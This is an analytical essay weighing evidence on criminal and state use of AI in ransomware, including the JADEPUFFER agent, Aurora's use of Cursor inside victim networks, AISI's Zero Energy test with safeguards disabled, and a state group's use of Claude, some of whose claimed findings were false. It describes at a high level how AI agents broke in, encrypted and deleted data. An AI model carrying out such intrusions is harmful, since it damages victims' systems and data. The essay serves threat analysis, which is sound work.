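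The remark about individual datasets is harder to reconcile with the commentary, which expects criminals to profit from the close analysis that MacColl had said did not suit them. His emphasis may have changed because AI could make that analysis much quicker. GuidePoint's report on FulcrumSec, which came out between the interview and the commentary, may also have influenced him, as may Lyne, who co-wrote the commentary. MacColl has not publicly explained the change, so these explanations are inferences.

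### What MacColl and Lyne ask of analysts and policymakers

MacColl and Lyne want analysts and policymakers to focus on where AI is making the existing criminal business easier to run, rather than on speculative visions of AI-driven crime. For now, they see the clearest signs of this after a gang has gained access. That would mean tracking how gangs negotiate and what happens to stolen files, as well as counting break-ins. Uren notes that other gangs are using AI to break in more often, so watching only the later stages would miss part of the change.

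GuidePoint expects criminals to use AI more for negotiation and data analysis in the near term. But FulcrumSec is still small. Ransomware.live's *Fulcrumsec* page listed 30 victims in November 2026, while Qilin claimed 659 in the first six months of the year. MacColl and Lyne write that there is "limited evidence of widespread adoption" of either use of stolen data.

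## Evidence that AI is doing more of the attacking

MacColl and Lyne doubt that criminals will widely adopt AI agents while their existing methods still pay well. In their RUSI commentary, they discuss only one attack by such an agent, JADEPUFFER. Researchers have since published evidence about other gangs, and a British government body has tested newer models against a well-defended network.

### JADEPUFFER

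The security company Sysdig reported the attack on 1 July 2026. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls it "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model". Sysdig uses the name JADEPUFFER for whoever ran the agent, though many later reports use it for the software. The agent got in through a known flaw in a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and collected passwords and keys there. It then attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases.

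Clark inferred from the attacker's code that a model was involved, without seeing the model itself. The code came in more than 600 separate pieces, full of comments explaining the purpose of each step, which people rarely write in code they will use once. After one login failed, a 15-line correction that dealt with the actual cause arrived 31 seconds later, and a person could hardly have written it that quickly. The evidence about planning is weaker, because Clark could not see what instructions the operator had given the agent.

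MacColl and Lyne say that a human was still choosing targets, building the infrastructure and overseeing the attack at every stage. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator password that Sysdig had not seen it steal, so the operator may have supplied it, which would fit their account. But Sysdig's evidence doesn't support human oversight at every stage, since 31 seconds leaves little time for anyone to approve a correction.

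The extortion was badly done. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note matches an example in Bitcoin's documentation, and the model may have reproduced it from its training data. However, the address also belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark could not tell whether the operator controls it. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, quoted in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), thought the operator behaved like an amateur. Sysdig reported no payment.

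The operator corrected the worst mistake within weeks. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a return to the same Langflow server later in July with purpose-built ransomware, whose keys the operator could recover. It targeted about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, which Clark estimates cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. It still could not steal data, and Clark saw no leak site, so a victim with good backups would have had little reason to pay. Clark mentions text planted for the attacker to read, so the server may have been a decoy, in which case nobody would have paid.

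Clark concludes that running ransomware now takes no more skill than running an agent. That is plausible for the break-in, but in two earlier cases that Uren describes, the hackers struggled to turn their access into cash, as one would expect from MacColl and Lyne's argument. One hacker used several language models to breach nine Mexican government agencies within weeks. The other, in Ethiopia, hacked at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks.

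### Aurora and 3AM

Two later cases involve active ransomware groups. On 27 August 2026, the day the commentary appeared, the security company Gambit published an investigation of Aurora, a group operating since about April. According to OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks*, Gambit obtained six weeks of logs showing an operator directing Cursor, a commercial AI coding agent, inside ten target organisations. Reuters reported confirmed breaches at seven or more companies.

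A second company, CloudSEK, found a server that an Aurora affiliate had left exposed. UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat Advisory* (2026) summarises its contents, which showed activity against more than twenty organisations in nine countries between April and July. The affiliate, a Russian speaker, used the AI to plan and carry out break-ins, and gained control over the main system of user accounts at seventeen of the organisations. The AI did much more than help with emails or debugging, although a person still instructed the agent.

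Only four of the victims CloudSEK identified later appeared on Aurora's extortion site. This has at least two possible explanations. Aurora may have gained more access than it could use, as Cl0p seems to have done with MOVEit. That would support MacColl and Lyne. Or some of the other victims may have paid to stay off the site, which would mean that AI-assisted break-ins were already profitable. No payment figures have come to light that would show which explanation is right.

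Human and machine work were more closely mixed in the 3AM case. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu of the security company Bitdefender describes how an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a British school's network in September 2026 and spread to other schools. Baciu thinks a person chose the next step while a language model handled errors and retries.

The main evidence is timing. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one word or rewritten all of it. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving to a new task took several minutes, about as long as a person might take to read the results and decide what to do. The commands also contained mistakes typical of a model generating commands without consulting the manual.

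Baciu could not examine the attacker's own machine, so a person may have been copying text to and from a chatbot. None of the techniques was new. The model seems to have taken over tedious work, mainly connecting the schools' separate account systems, where one wrong setting stops everything. That fits MacColl and Lyne's view of AI as a productivity tool, though it also replaces some skilled labour. As with Aurora, there is no known payment.

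### INC, Lynx and the falling-profit condition

In June 2026 criminals used AI to collect large numbers of login details in a campaign called FortiBleed. Uren reports that the campaign is linked to the ransomware groups INC and Lynx, and that the stolen logins were used for data extortion. Fewer victims of data extortion now pay, and Uren says these groups are using AI to break in more often to make up the difference. FulcrumSec, by contrast, uses AI to get more out of each victim.

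If only one in ten victims paid instead of one in five, the invented crew from earlier would need to handle 100 victims instead of 50 to earn the same $5 million with this strategy. AI that only helped with breaking in would not be enough, because the crew would also have to deal with twice as many victims. But Uren notes that data extortion is easier to carry out than encryption, so a crew that stopped encrypting might have time for them.

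If Uren is right about the motive, INC and Lynx are responding to falling returns as MacColl and Lyne would expect. That supports their theory of why criminals innovate, but it weakens their forecast of slow change. They expect criminals to use AI agents widely only if profits fall, and that fall may already have begun. GuidePoint's figures for Akira and Qilin also suggest this.

So the condition is probably met for some gangs. It is less clear for ransomware as a whole, because Uren gives no income figures for INC or Lynx, and two groups do not amount to widespread adoption.

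Gangs with a profitable routine have a reason to keep it, but the condition doesn't cover new groups like Aurora, which have no routine to give up. Aurora's operator was using Cursor by 8 April, around the time the group was first reported active. If newcomers build their operations around AI from the start, its use could spread even while older gangs are doing well.

### What the models can do in tests

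The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, published results on 1 December 2026 from its hardest simulated network so far. The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike an earlier test network, had no deliberately planted way in.

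Each model started with a connection to the network but no login. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to gain administrator control of the company's research systems. The success counts below come from KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, and the times and costs come from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
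|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier test networks. Progress has been quick. Until April 2026, no publicly released model had finished AISI's previous test, an attack on a small and weakly defended company. Zero Energy took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

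The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Automated security software was running, but there was no security team to notice an intruder and respond. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them.

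In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published the same day, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies quotes the agency as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of official security standards. The NCSC also cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and said such attacks would probably be detectable. It expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027.

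A successful test is not evidence that criminals are doing the same. They would need a capable model without working safeguards, and they would face defenders who could interrupt them. The test also stopped at administrator control, before any theft, negotiation or payment. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters most for a ransomware crew. Still, a few hundred dollars is very little compared with an affiliate's share of a large ransom.

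A shortage of observed cases also does not show that criminals are not using AI. Investigators know about Aurora's methods because someone left records exposed, and they identified JADEPUFFER's agent partly from its verbose code. A more careful group would leave less evidence, so known cases probably overrepresent careless criminals, who may also be worse at getting paid. The models that solved Zero Energy are also too new to have had much effect on attacks reported by early December.

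### Forecasts and George Balston's disagreement

The NCSC had already issued a warning with its annual report in November. Poireault (2026) reports in *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* that the agency considers AI-powered malware "highly likely" to feature in ransomware attacks on British critical infrastructure by 2028. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, also said there could be an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, because AI can find weaknesses that organisations have long tolerated. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had seen a surge in newly found flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation.

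The 2028 forecast could come true without proving MacColl and Lyne wrong, because an attack could use AI and still make money in the usual way. The agency's own summary, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), is close to their view. It describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. A forecast by Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI conflicts with their view more directly. *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reports his prediction that ransomware techniques will change significantly within a year and that AI will make attacks more profitable.

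RUSI itself published a different view three weeks after the commentary. George Balston writes in *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* that criminals are "rapidly adopting AI", whereas MacColl and Lyne had called adoption "incremental". Balston cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals preparing a mass attack with a zero-day exploit that Google was highly confident they had developed with AI. He also cites Anthropic's finding that criminals increasingly use models to write malware and steal data, and OpenAI's account of a Cambodian scam network that used ChatGPT.

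The Google case is the most important of these for MacColl and Lyne's argument. Hughes and colleagues had found no credible account on criminal forums of anyone using a language model to discover a new flaw, but the Google case is strong evidence that some criminals had used AI to exploit one. However, the case concerns access, which MacColl and Lyne think gangs already have plenty of, and it does not show how much the attack would have earned. The scam network is weaker evidence about ransomware, because scams depend on producing huge numbers of messages. Balston shows that criminals are using AI for more kinds of work, but the ransomware business may still have changed little so far.

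Balston is mainly concerned about future misuse. Most documented misuse has involved models that companies run on their own computers, where they can block users or add safeguards, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Balston estimates that renting the hardware to run a leading one costs £31,000 to £34,000 a month, which would deter an amateur but not a gang with Qilin's income. Criminals can also use hosting companies, and none of the five whose documentation he reviewed described a compulsory safety filter on every request. If the NCSC is right about 2027, the gap between what models can do in tests and what criminals can obtain will soon shrink.

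MacColl does not appear to have responded publicly to Balston, the Aurora and 3AM findings or the December test.

### State hackers

MacColl has said little in public about how states use AI for hacking. His clearest remarks on AI before the commentary were about criminals, in evidence he gave to a House of Commons sub-committee on economic security in July 2025. He said that people could "get quite caught up in thinking about AI-enabled cyber-crime" (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said criminal tactics had barely changed in four or five years because they were still highly lucrative and the official response had not forced criminals to change. He made much the same argument with Lyne a year later.

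At the same hearing he asked how Britain was preparing for a crisis or conflict with another state, and whether the government would have enough control over the security of privately run infrastructure. He did not mention AI, but another witness, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, warned that AI tools make it cheaper to become a strategic threat. *Malware to Marketplaces*, a RUSI Journal article by Lyne, MacColl and Nurse, examines the crossover between criminals and states.

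The argument about profit does not apply to state hackers. A ransomware gang that cannot get into one company can try another, but a spy agency that wants a particular ministry's emails cannot switch targets, so access can limit a state even when many organisations are vulnerable. Sometimes access is the whole aim, as in the Chinese operation Volt Typhoon, which Ciaran Martin described to the sub-committee. Its hackers gained footholds in critical infrastructure that they could use for disruption later. AI that found more ways in would directly help such an operation. State hackers also need not wait for profits to fall before trying something new, because governments fund them.

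In the best-known example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps. The operators had to check Claude's results because they overstated what it had found and sometimes included false login details.

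Outside researchers questioned Anthropic's account. The company had not published the technical traces others needed to verify it, and some doubted that the model had worked as independently as Anthropic described. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story because it sells AI for cyber defence. Its admission that most of the attacks failed and that Claude made things up makes the account somewhat more credible. The low success rate is not very reassuring, because a single break-in at the right organisation could justify the whole campaign for a spy agency, even if it made no money.
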